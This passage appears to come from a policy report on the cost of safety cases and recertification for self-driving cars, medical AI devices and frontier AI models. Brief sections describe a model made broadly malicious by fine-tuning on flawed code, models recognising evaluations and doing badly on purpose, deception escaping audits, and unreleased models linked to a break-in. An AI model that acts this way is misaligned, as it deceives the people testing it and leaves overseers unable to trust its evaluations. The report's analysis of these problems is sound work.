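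NHTSA is separately reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The agency estimates the affected fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. The accusation is unproven, but a safety case for a driverless car would have to cover this kind of behavior.

### Safety-case rules for automated vehicles

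The UN adopted two versions of its automated driving rules in June 2026. One is a template that countries such as the United States can write into their own law. The other, Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognize one another's approvals. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), those countries have six months to block it, so it should take effect in January 2027.

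Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft rules' requirements for a safety case. The manufacturer has to define where the system will drive, including the types of road, speeds and weather. It then has to identify the hazards and show, through track tests, public-road tests and simulation, that it has dealt with them. It also has to show that its simulations are credible, since leaving out erratic pedestrians, for example, would make a car look safer than it is. The car must record safety data for use after an incident.

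The rules set no numerical limit on risk. They require, for example, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and leave the manufacturer to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. The first applicants therefore can't be sure what will satisfy the authority. A British paper from September, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, found requirements in Regulation 185 that had no matching instructions for assessing them. A workshop on how to apply the rules first met in October.

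There seems to be no public estimate of what such a safety case costs. Any estimate would have the same problem as the EU's AI Act figures, because a robotaxi developer would do much of the testing anyway. Siddartha Khastgir, a vehicle safety researcher quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), expects common rules to prevent the fragmented approaches that have created extra work for developers. British officials have also raised the idea of approving a driving system separately from the car. A supplier could then avoid a full assessment for every model that uses its system, but it might withhold information from the carmaker, and it could be unclear who is legally responsible.

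The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, but they covered only small production runs. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended those rules in March 2026. The reasoning, as reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law, is to lift the limit first for cars that park themselves. Automated parking is a sensible place to start because the speeds are low and the setting is simple.

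Britain will require self-driving vehicles to be authorized under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government published draft safety principles in June. The full system is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Self-driving vehicles are meant to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The company responsible for an authorized vehicle must also have adequate financial standing, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. This requirement addresses Shavell's worry about companies too poor to pay for the harm they cause.

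The United States has no federal safety-case requirement. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, may add a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would require a safety case for Levels 3 to 5, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Manufacturers could certify their own safety cases, according to a Smart Cities Dive report on an earlier draft. By June the bill still lacked bipartisan support in the committee responsible for it.

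A separate bill on trucks got further. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The bill would require manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. A Level 3 truck would still need a qualified person in the driver's seat, and that person's monitoring time would count toward the legal limit on driving hours. Trucking companies would therefore save little by using Level 3 trucks and would have a strong reason to aim for Level 4.

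For private cars, the SELF DRIVE Act could have the opposite effect, because it would add to the cost of Level 3 but not of Level 2. A carmaker with a very capable system would then have another reason to keep the driver responsible. The UN's approval rule for Level 2 narrows that gap in Europe. Requiring a full safety case for every lane-keeping system would narrow it further, but could also make simple features that prevent crashes too expensive for cheaper cars.

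## The cost of updating an approved product

A carmaker that gets an automated vehicle approved will soon want to change the vehicle's software. But the evidence it gave the authority came from the old version, and a fix for one fault can cause another. The carmaker therefore has to show that its safety argument still holds. This is called recertification.

*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) lists the work that follows a wireless update. The company validates the system again, checks whether the update broke anything, and regenerates its evidence. It may also have to requalify the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. The paper's formula for total certification cost has a separate term for recertification, but the paper has no measured value for it.

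### Why approval favors products that stay the same

Companies can avoid recertification by not updating the product. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI after sale, manufacturers generally lock AI devices once they are authorized. Many manufacturers sell static models in Europe because of the cost and paperwork of reassessment, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*.

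A locked model is easier to assess, but it can become less accurate as conditions change. If a hospital buys new scanners, for example, a program trained on images from the old ones may miss more tumors. *AEGIS* points out that this gradual decline isn't a reportable event, so the FDA's database of injuries and malfunctions can't capture it.

### The best interval between updates

Suppose each recertification costs F, and the loss from running an old version grows steadily as the version ages. This loss includes the errors a newer version would have avoided. When a version is t years old, it causes losses at a rate of g × t per year. If the company updates every T years, the losses between one update and the next add up to gT²/2. Adding F and dividing by T gives the average yearly cost:

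F/T + gT/2

Frequent updates raise the first term and reduce the second. The derivative with respect to T is −F/T² + g/2, which is zero when:

T = √(2F/g)

For example, if F is $2 million and g is $24 million per year squared, the yearly loss rate rises by $2 million with each month of age. The best interval is then √(4/24) years, or about 4.9 months.

| Time between updates | Recertification ($ million a year) | Loss from old versions ($ million a year) | Total ($ million a year) |
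|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 24.0 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 months | 8.0 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| 4.9 months | 4.9 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 12 months | 2.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| 24 months | 1.0 | 24.0 | 25.0 |

Cutting F to a quarter, or $500,000, halves the best interval to about 2.4 months and halves the yearly cost to $4.9 million.

A company will wait too long to update if other people bear most of the losses. If patients bear three-quarters of them, the company acts as if g were a quarter of its true value and updates about every 10 months.

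The formula also does not include the wait for a decision. If review takes d years, each version is d years old when it reaches users, which adds g × d to the yearly cost. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) gives a median of 170.5 days for ordinary 510(k)s for AI devices. In the example, a wait that long would add $11.2 million a year, more than all the other costs combined. For a Special 510(k), a shorter review for some changes to a company's own device, the median was 29 days. That wait would add $1.9 million a year.

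The formula's most important omission is urgent safety fixes. It assumes that losses grow smoothly, but a company may suddenly discover that its infusion pump sometimes gives ten times the intended dose. If the fault does $1 million of harm a week, the company should pay for recertification immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled update. Even then, the pump would do about $24 million of harm during a 170-day review unless the company withdrew it or found a temporary remedy. Regulators therefore need a faster route for repairs. The FDA, for instance, generally doesn't require a new 510(k) for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity. But a rushed repair can introduce a new fault, and the formula leaves out this risk because it treats every update as an improvement.

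### Change-impact analysis in avionics

An avionics company can reduce F by repeating only the work that a change affects. To find out which work that is, it carries out a change-impact analysis. The trade association AIA (2022) describes the preferred approach, which works roughly like this:

1. The team lists the parts of the product it will change.
2. It looks for other parts that the change could affect, such as a function that reads the same data.
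3. It classifies the change by risk, from minor to substantial.
4. It verifies the changed and affected parts again, and keeps the old evidence for the rest.

Whether a change is classified as major or minor also affects how the company gets it approved. According to a draft FAA circular (2009), with edits by a trade group for parts suppliers, the classification determines how early and how closely the agency gets involved. A company can usually make a minor change under a procedure the FAA has already accepted, but it has to submit evidence for a major one. This gives companies a reason to classify changes as minor.

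Suppose a company changes the color of a fuel warning. The company's DO-178C records link the warning to its code and tests, so engineers can find what the change might affect. If the warning shares a processor with the autopilot, they also have to check that the new code doesn't slow the autopilot down. If the two are properly isolated, the existing evidence for the autopilot is still valid.

### Approving changes to AI devices in advance

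In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve some device changes before companies make them. The company describes the changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts for AI devices:

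- The description of modifications lists specific changes, such as retraining on more scans from the same kinds of patients. It also gives the expected frequency of updates and states whether software will make them automatically.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass mark in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will control the risks.

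To make a change, the company checks that the plan covers it and then follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the company records the change, updates the labeling where necessary and releases the version without another submission. If the version fails, or the plan doesn't cover a significant change, the company will probably need a new submission. Releasing the change without one would generally make the device illegal to sell.

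The plan can't change the device's intended use. The law also limits gradual drift. If a company uses a device with a plan as the predicate for a new 510(k), it must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorized before the planned changes.

Fibresolve analyzes chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker updated it by adding a second AI model that also considers age, sex and lung capacity. The company's study, *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the old one, and raised three fewer false alarms. Those differences could be due to chance, but the test only had to show that the new version was not much worse.

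That test was fairly lenient, because the plan allowed a drop of up to 10 percentage points, which would mean missing about eight more of the 83 patients. The patients' data also came from 2005 to 2018, so the result is weak evidence of how the update performs with today's scanners.

### How often companies use the FDA's plans

Most AI devices don't have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

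Other counts of predetermined change control plans are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone. *2025 Year in Review* (Shrestha, 2025) found 30 among 295 clearances that year, using a list compiled partly with AI. Together they total 58, so they can't both be consistent with 43 over three years. Inconsistent FDA records may explain some of the disagreement. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identified 34 radiology devices with plans and found that the agency's database conflicted with its published summaries for nine of them.

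Most changes in the radiology plans involved retraining on new data, supporting more equipment or optimizing the algorithm. The public summaries did not specify how far accuracy would have to fall before the company retrained the model.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers have not yet been identified. Some manufacturers may not intend to change their devices. Others may not know what they will want to change, or may prefer to wait and file a Special 510(k). In the second quarter of 2026, Innolitics counted 12 Special 510(k)s for AI devices, including one for changes to the model and outputs of Lunit's mammography software. It also found that 12 of 86 authorizations mentioned a plan.

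According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the act requires a new assessment for a substantial change unless the company described the change in the original assessment, but it doesn't specify how detailed that description must be.

### Software updates for cars

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates for vehicles in countries that apply it. The software company itemis notes that it applies to updates installed in a workshop as well as those sent wirelessly. The process has five main steps:

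1. The manufacturer sets up a system for managing updates, which it needs before it can get type approval.
2. It gives the approved software in each system an identifier. The testing company UL uses steering as an example: the identifier begins with "RX79", after UN Regulation 79 on steering, and ends with a number for the software version.
3. Before each update, the manufacturer checks whether the change affects the type approval. New icons on the map probably don't, but a change to how the car steers itself probably does.
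4. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer applies for an extension or a new approval.
5. The manufacturer installs the update, with a way to restore the old version if installation fails.

Updating cars already on the road is more complicated because type approval and vehicle registration come under different laws. In a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) asked governments to harmonize national laws so that manufacturers could send approved updates to registered cars. A later document on GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* page was still clarifying how the identifiers apply to such updates.

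American carmakers can generally send out an update without asking NHTSA, so they can fix a dangerous fault the same day, or introduce one.

### Why general-purpose models are hard to re-approve in parts

Avionics engineers can reuse evidence from an earlier approval because they can work out which parts of a system a change affects. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a large language model, which uses many of the same parameters to write code, discuss medicine and refuse dangerous requests. Retraining it for one of these tasks can change how it performs the others.

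In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes answered questions unrelated to code by giving malicious advice or praising the idea of AI enslaving humans. A change-impact analysis that covered only programming would have missed this. If a small edit could affect any behavior, the developer may have to repeat nearly all the tests, so F is almost as high for a small change as for a large one. That encourages developers to combine many changes in each update, which makes it harder to find the cause of a new fault.

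The FDA's plans work best when a company can predict both the change and the test it should pass. A developer can plan to retrain a mammography program on 10,000 more scans, but may not know what a new general-purpose model can do until after training it. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan doesn't allow a company to add new intended uses or replace models without restriction. The UN process is similarly hard to apply to a language model, which has no separate file for medical advice that a developer could update without changing the rest.

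An AI product can also change without retraining. For example, a bank might give its chatbot a tool for making transfers when previously it could only explain how they work. The model is the same, but its mistakes can now empty a customer's account. Changing the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation can also alter its behavior. An identifier for an approved product would therefore have to cover the model, its instructions, its tools and its safety filters. Even that would not cover everything, because a chatbot that searches the web reads pages that other people can change at any time. A company that builds on another developer's model may also have little control over when that model changes.

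*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) notes that regulators designed approval for products that stay fixed, but some AI agents keep changing after release. One response is to repeat a standard set of tests after every change. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper suggests this for generative AI devices, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). Automated tests cost little to repeat, but they can find only the problems someone thought to test for.

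Test results become less reliable if the developer also uses the tests to choose the update. If a developer tries 20 updates that are no improvement, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* discusses this kind of risk where an AI judge scores the candidates, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update chosen that way. That would provide stronger evidence but bring back much of the cost that automated testing saves.

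## What safety cases for frontier models require and cost

No US or EU law requires a developer to get approval before it releases a frontier model. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models comes closest to requiring a safety case, but the code is voluntary, and the developer decides whether its own argument is good enough.

### The law in December 2026

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws, but only California's is in force. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three. All of them cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of their duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, publish a report before releasing a new model, and tell the state about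 serious safety incidents. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, if a frontier model contributed to it in certain ways, such as by helping someone build a weapon.

The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois's framework and audit duties start a year later. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). New York passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

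*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. The Illinois audit is similar. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

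The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. These developers must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). They can follow the code of practice or show compliance in another way.

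Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The European Commission's *Article 92* allows officials to evaluate a model themselves, through its ordinary interface or its source code, and *Article 93* allows them to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

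These powers don't include approving models before release. A developer that follows the code gives the EU's AI Office its safety report by the day of release, and can get up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version. The public may therefore be using the model before officials have the full report. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

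The US federal government offers only voluntary testing. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, a developer can give federal evaluators up to 30 days' access to a model with advanced hacking abilities before sharing it with other trusted partners. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government has no veto and that the 30 days are a maximum rather than a required wait.

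Britain's government said in 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but no law seems to impose them yet. The government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

| | Status in December 2026 | Safety case | Published framework | Outside audit | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force | No | Yes | No | None; fines up to $1 million |
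| New York | Starts January 2027 | No | Yes | No | None; fines up to $3 million |
| Illinois | Starts January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | No | Yes | Yes, every year | None; fines up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | Act in force; code voluntary | In substance, under the code | Summary only, where needed | Outside testing of models, with exceptions | No approval needed; Commission can seek restriction or recall |
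| US executive order | Voluntary | No | No | No, but government testing | None |
| Britain | Voluntary | No | No | No, but government testing | None |

### What goes into a frontier safety case

For each model, developers that follow the EU code write a "Model Report", which is effectively a safety case. The report must contain a detailed justification for why the model's risks are acceptable, the supporting evidence, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the requirements.

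Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at finding software flaws and has to argue that criminals won't use it to shut down a hospital network. The argument has five parts.

To make its claim, the developer first defines tiers of risk that it can measure, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. One tier might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without expert help. The developer then explains which safeguards a model needs at each tier and why the remaining risk would be acceptable. It also adds a safety margin. For example, if its tests might understate the model's ability by 20%, it should treat a model that falls 10% short of a tier as having reached that tier.

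In capability tests, the developer runs the model on practice networks and compares its results with those of human experts. The developer must try hard to bring out the model's full ability, since a criminal would, and that usually means testing a version with few or no safeguards. The report explains how the developer ran and scored each test, and includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's work so that officials can judge the results themselves.

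If the model falls well short of the tier, the developer can argue that it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. This is the cheapest kind of safety case, but it is becoming harder to make. Singer and colleagues note that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. Once a model can do the harm, the case has to rest on the model's safeguards.

To limit misuse of a model's hacking abilities, the developer might filter its answers, train it to refuse harmful requests, or offer those abilities only to vetted security firms. It then needs skilled people to attack these safeguards, and must describe the safeguards' limitations in the report. The safety case must also cover theft, because a thief who copies the model can run it without the filters. The developer states which attackers its security should withstand, including its own employees, and how it will stop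 them.

The developer attaches any reports from independent evaluators to the safety case and explains why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it has to show that it qualified for an exception. The value of the reports depends on how much access the evaluators had, and developers often limit it. An evaluator who can only send prompts to the finished product can't tell how dangerous the model would be without its filters.

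The developer must update the report if something seriously undermines the argument, such as a near miss or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If the developer is making the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Its most capable models need an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed. If the model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must report it within five days of learning of the model's involvement, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

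The developer can reuse some of this work for its next model. The code doesn't require it to repeat assessments that are still appropriate, but the savings vary between the parts.

| Part | Reusable for the next model | Has to be done again |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Risk tiers and the reasons for them | The argument that this model's risk is acceptable; new tiers if it reaches the highest one |
| Capability tests | Practice networks, scoring software, results from human experts | All results; harder tests if the model finds the old ones easy |
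| Safeguard tests | Filters, known attack methods, most of the security against theft | Attacks on the new model |
| Outside review | Contracts, secure test facilities, findings about how the company makes decisions | Findings about the model |
| Upkeep | Monitoring software and incident procedures | The conditions that would undermine the argument |

Developers can reuse mostly equipment and procedures from earlier safety cases. Most of the results, which are the evidence, don't carry over because a new frontier model may differ from the last one in every respect. The code allows developers to do less work for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one they have already assessed, but a model that advances the frontier will probably have trouble qualifying.

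### What an audit would cost

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the best available prices. It proposes four levels of audit. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and accepts fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | Estimated price | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | The model through an interface, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Anything the company hides; abilities that are hard to bring out |
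| 2 (moderate) | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, internal records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed models; long-running concealment |
| 3 (high) | Years | All models, training data and safety decisions | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

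Brundage and colleagues call these loose estimates "with very high uncertainty" and give no breakdown. Many of them work for organizations that evaluate AI models or promote audits, so they have a reason to make auditing look affordable. A shortage of auditors could also push prices up. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify under the Illinois law at first, because financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers lack experience with audits. In 2028 every large developer that the law covers will need one of these firms.

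In an Illinois audit, the auditor checks compliance and gets access to all documents reasonably necessary for that, but the law doesn't seem to require new tests of the model. The audit could therefore be cheaper than a level 2 audit, but less informative about whether the model is dangerous.

The price per audit understates the yearly cost if findings expire quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes. A developer that bought a level 1 audit for each of four major releases a year would spend $1.2 million to $2.4 million, at least the lowest price of a level 2 audit. Those audits would still provide little information about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend checking things that change slowly, such as security and management, once or twice a year, checking models when they change, and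 monitoring their behavior automatically in between.

An audit is also only one part of a safety case. The developer has to pay for computing power and for its own staff to build the tests, run them and write the argument. There seems to be no public figure for what any developer has spent on this for a particular model. The system cards that developers publish with new models describe many of the tests but generally don't give their cost.

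Even a full estimate of the cost would include work that the developer would have done anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already test their models internally and hire outsiders to attack them before major releases. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the EU code's safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices", so following it must cost extra. American developers can spread much of the cost across states. Latham & Watkins expects a company that already complies in California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit.

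### Cost as a share of investment

The Future Society, a think tank, estimated in 2023 that complying with the EU's planned rules would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model. The estimate predates the final act and the code, so it is mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much the share depends on the size of the investment. A $1 million audit is 1.34% of a $75 million investment and 0.07% of a $1.4 billion one.

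Audit fees are small relative to the revenue of the companies that the state laws cover. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The EU code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to its safety chapter. If all 15 bought a $1 million audit every year, they would spend a total of $15 million a year.

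The threshold matters more for smaller developers. The drafters warned that hundreds of models could exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Many would be well behind the frontier by then. For a start-up spending $20 million on a model, the same audit would take 5% of the budget. The code lets small companies submit less detailed reports, but an outside auditor may not charge them less.

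In Illinois, a developer that skipped a $1 million audit and paid the maximum fine for a first violation would be no worse off financially, leaving aside any harm to its reputation. In the EU, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a developer with turnover of $50 billion, which could far exceed the cost of compliance.

### The cost of delay

Delay can cost a large developer far more than the audit itself. While a new model waits, customers can still use the old one, so the developer loses only the difference:

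cost of delay = extra weekly profit from the new model × weeks of delay

Suppose the new model would raise revenue by 20%, and half of that increase would be profit. The extra profit is then 10% of the developer's current revenue. Both percentages are invented, but the results scale in proportion to each. The first row uses the $500 million threshold in the state laws.

| Annual revenue | Extra profit per week | 30-day delay | Three-month delay |
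|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.0 million | $4.1 million | $12.5 million |
| $5 billion | $9.6 million | $41 million | $125 million |
| $50 billion | $96 million | $412 million | $1.25 billion |

A $600,000 audit would cost the smallest of these developers as much as four or five days of delay, and the largest as much as just over an hour of delay. A large developer choosing between a cheap audit and a fast one should therefore nearly always pay for the fast one.

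The delay also recurs with each release. If a developer releases three such models a year and delays each by 30 days, the yearly cost is three times the figure in the table, or more than $1.2 billion for a developer with $50 billion in revenue.

These figures assume that the release waits for the whole review. But evaluators can work while the developer is still finishing the product, and the federal testing could run alongside tests that developers already do. The review would then delay the release only by the time it continues after all other work is done. However, evaluators who start early may test a version that differs from the one released.

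A developer stands to lose more from a safety review that delays it alone than from one that delays every developer. If a rival releases a better model during the wait, some customers will switch and may not come back, so the loss continues after the delay ends. If the rule delays all developers equally, none gains customers at another's expense, and they earn much of the profit later instead of losing it.

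The calculation also leaves out the effects on everyone except the developer. Users lose whatever the new model would have done for them in those weeks. But if the review finds that the model would help criminals break into hospitals, the delay may prevent harm far greater than the lost profit.

### When no evidence would be enough

Some standards would be impossible to meet however much the developer spent. If a law required proof that a model has less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, the developer would need about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe, by the 3/n rule. The developer will probably replace the model within a year or two. Running a million copies at once doesn't help much, because the copies don't provide independent evidence. If a criminal finds a way past the safeguards, it will work on every copy.

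The developer therefore has to argue from tests, which are weak evidence if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. The EU code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately doing badly on it.

Suppose reviewers think there is a 1% chance that a model is hiding a dangerous tendency, and the law requires them to get that below 0.1%. A model with nothing to hide passes every test. The number of clean tests they need depends on how likely each test is to expose a model that is hiding something:

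- If each test has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, about 230 tests are enough.
- If the chance is 0.01%, they need about 23,000.
- If the model recognizes every test, it will always pass, just as a harmless model would. The reviewers' suspicion stays at 1% after any number of tests.

In the last case, the cost of meeting the standard by testing has no upper limit. The developer would need another kind of evidence, such as a reliable way to read the model's intentions from its internal workings, but nobody yet has a method that would satisfy a demanding reviewer. The developer could instead claim only that the model is safe for a limited use. A model that can't reach the internet and only answers questions about tax forms may be safe enough even if its intentions are unknown, but it is worth much less.

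Audits of the company face a similar limit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 3 audits as very difficult at best and level 4 audits as infeasible. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Until then, no auditor could meet a government requirement for level 4.

If a standard is impossible to meet, the chance of approval in the choice model, p, is zero. Certified sale is then worth −F, so no sensible developer applies. Critics of strict rules see this as a flaw because a rule nobody can meet produces no safety evidence and may lead developers to deploy their models some other way.

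Supporters reply that the requirement is meant to stop such models. Aviation authorities won't let a new airliner fly if nobody can show that its wings will stay on, and few people would call that an excessive compliance cost. The EU code applies the same principle by committing developers not to proceed with a model unless they have determined that its risks are acceptable.

The reply is right that the loss is limited even if the cost of proof is not. A developer that can't meet the standard will give up, losing the money it has already spent and the profit the model would have earned. The public loses the model's benefits but avoids its risks, which may well be a good trade if those risks include an irreversible catastrophe.

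But the airliner comparison is imperfect because engineers know how to show that a wing is strong enough, so the requirement separates good wings from bad ones. If no AI model could pass, however safe it was, the rule would ban all models of that kind, safe and dangerous alike, until the science improved. Such a ban could be justified, but its supporters would have to show that it prevents more harm than it causes, taking into account what people would use instead. They would also have to say what evidence would end it.

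Current laws avoid the problem by letting developers set their own standards. California's law lets each developer define its own risk thresholds, and the EU code lets each developer write its own criteria for acceptable risk, though the AI Office can challenge them. A developer can therefore nearly always meet the requirement, if necessary by choosing a standard its model already passes.

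## Where frontier developers could deploy instead

Developers have little reason to avoid requirements they can nearly always meet, but a law that required an approved safety case before public release would give them more. A developer could respond by keeping its best model inside the company, offering it only to chosen partners, publishing it for anyone to download, training a model small enough to escape the law, or selling only in other countries. Developers already do most of these things, usually for reasons unrelated to assurance cost, so clear cases of avoidance are hard to find.

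### Internal deployment

Internal deployment means a developer uses its own model inside the company without releasing it to customers. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a system called Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Anthropic staff used Model 2 and the partner-only Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, data generation and multi-step tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

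The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. On a broader index of abilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of normal progress.

Developers also use models internally before they release them. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, estimates in *Under the Radar* that the best unreleased models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. It attributes the lag to ordinary product work, such as training models to refuse harmful requests and making them cheaper to run. Some of that work is assurance, but much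 of it would happen even if no law required it.

Internal use is valuable. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code the company adds to its products and that its research is significantly faster as a result, though not twice as fast. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that staff can also use versions without the usual safeguards and connect them to the company's own code and computers.

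But a developer can use a model internally whether or not it also sells it, so these benefits aren't in themselves a reason to hold it back. Release reduces them in two ways: customers use up computing power that researchers could have used, and rivals can learn from the model's answers. The developer gains from release if:

S − F > L

where S is the extra profit from selling the model, F is the assurance cost including delay, and L is the internal value it loses by sharing.

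For the developer with $5 billion in revenue from the earlier delay example, S is about $500 million in the first year. A 30-day delay and a $1 million audit together cost about $42 million, so the developer should release the model unless L, the cost of sharing it, is more than $458 million. If L is $600 million because computing power is scarce, the developer keeps the model internal even if assurance is free. An outsider who sees only that the model is unreleased can't tell whether the cost of assurance or the cost of sharing was responsible.

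The companies don't mention the cost of assurance in their own explanations. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. thezvi suggests that Model 2 may be too specialized or too dangerous to sell, or that Anthropic may not want to speed up its rivals. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, but it has since released the model.

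In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely. Both companies said they were willing to slow down for safety.

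This is a safety reason, but it is hard to separate from assurance. OpenAI lacked the evidence to show that Astra fell below the company's own danger level. In the choice model, that is a low chance of approval, p, whatever the tests cost. Better tests won't make a model known to be dangerous fit for release, but they might help one that is safe but can't yet be proven so.

A developer could also sell a model's work without selling access to the model. Mills describes proposals to offer the strongest models' abilities through products for business, science and mathematics. A drug company, for example, could buy a list of promising molecules and never send the model a prompt. A law that applies only when outsiders get access to the model might not cover that sale.

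A model that a developer uses only internally can still do harm outside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

### Laws on internal use

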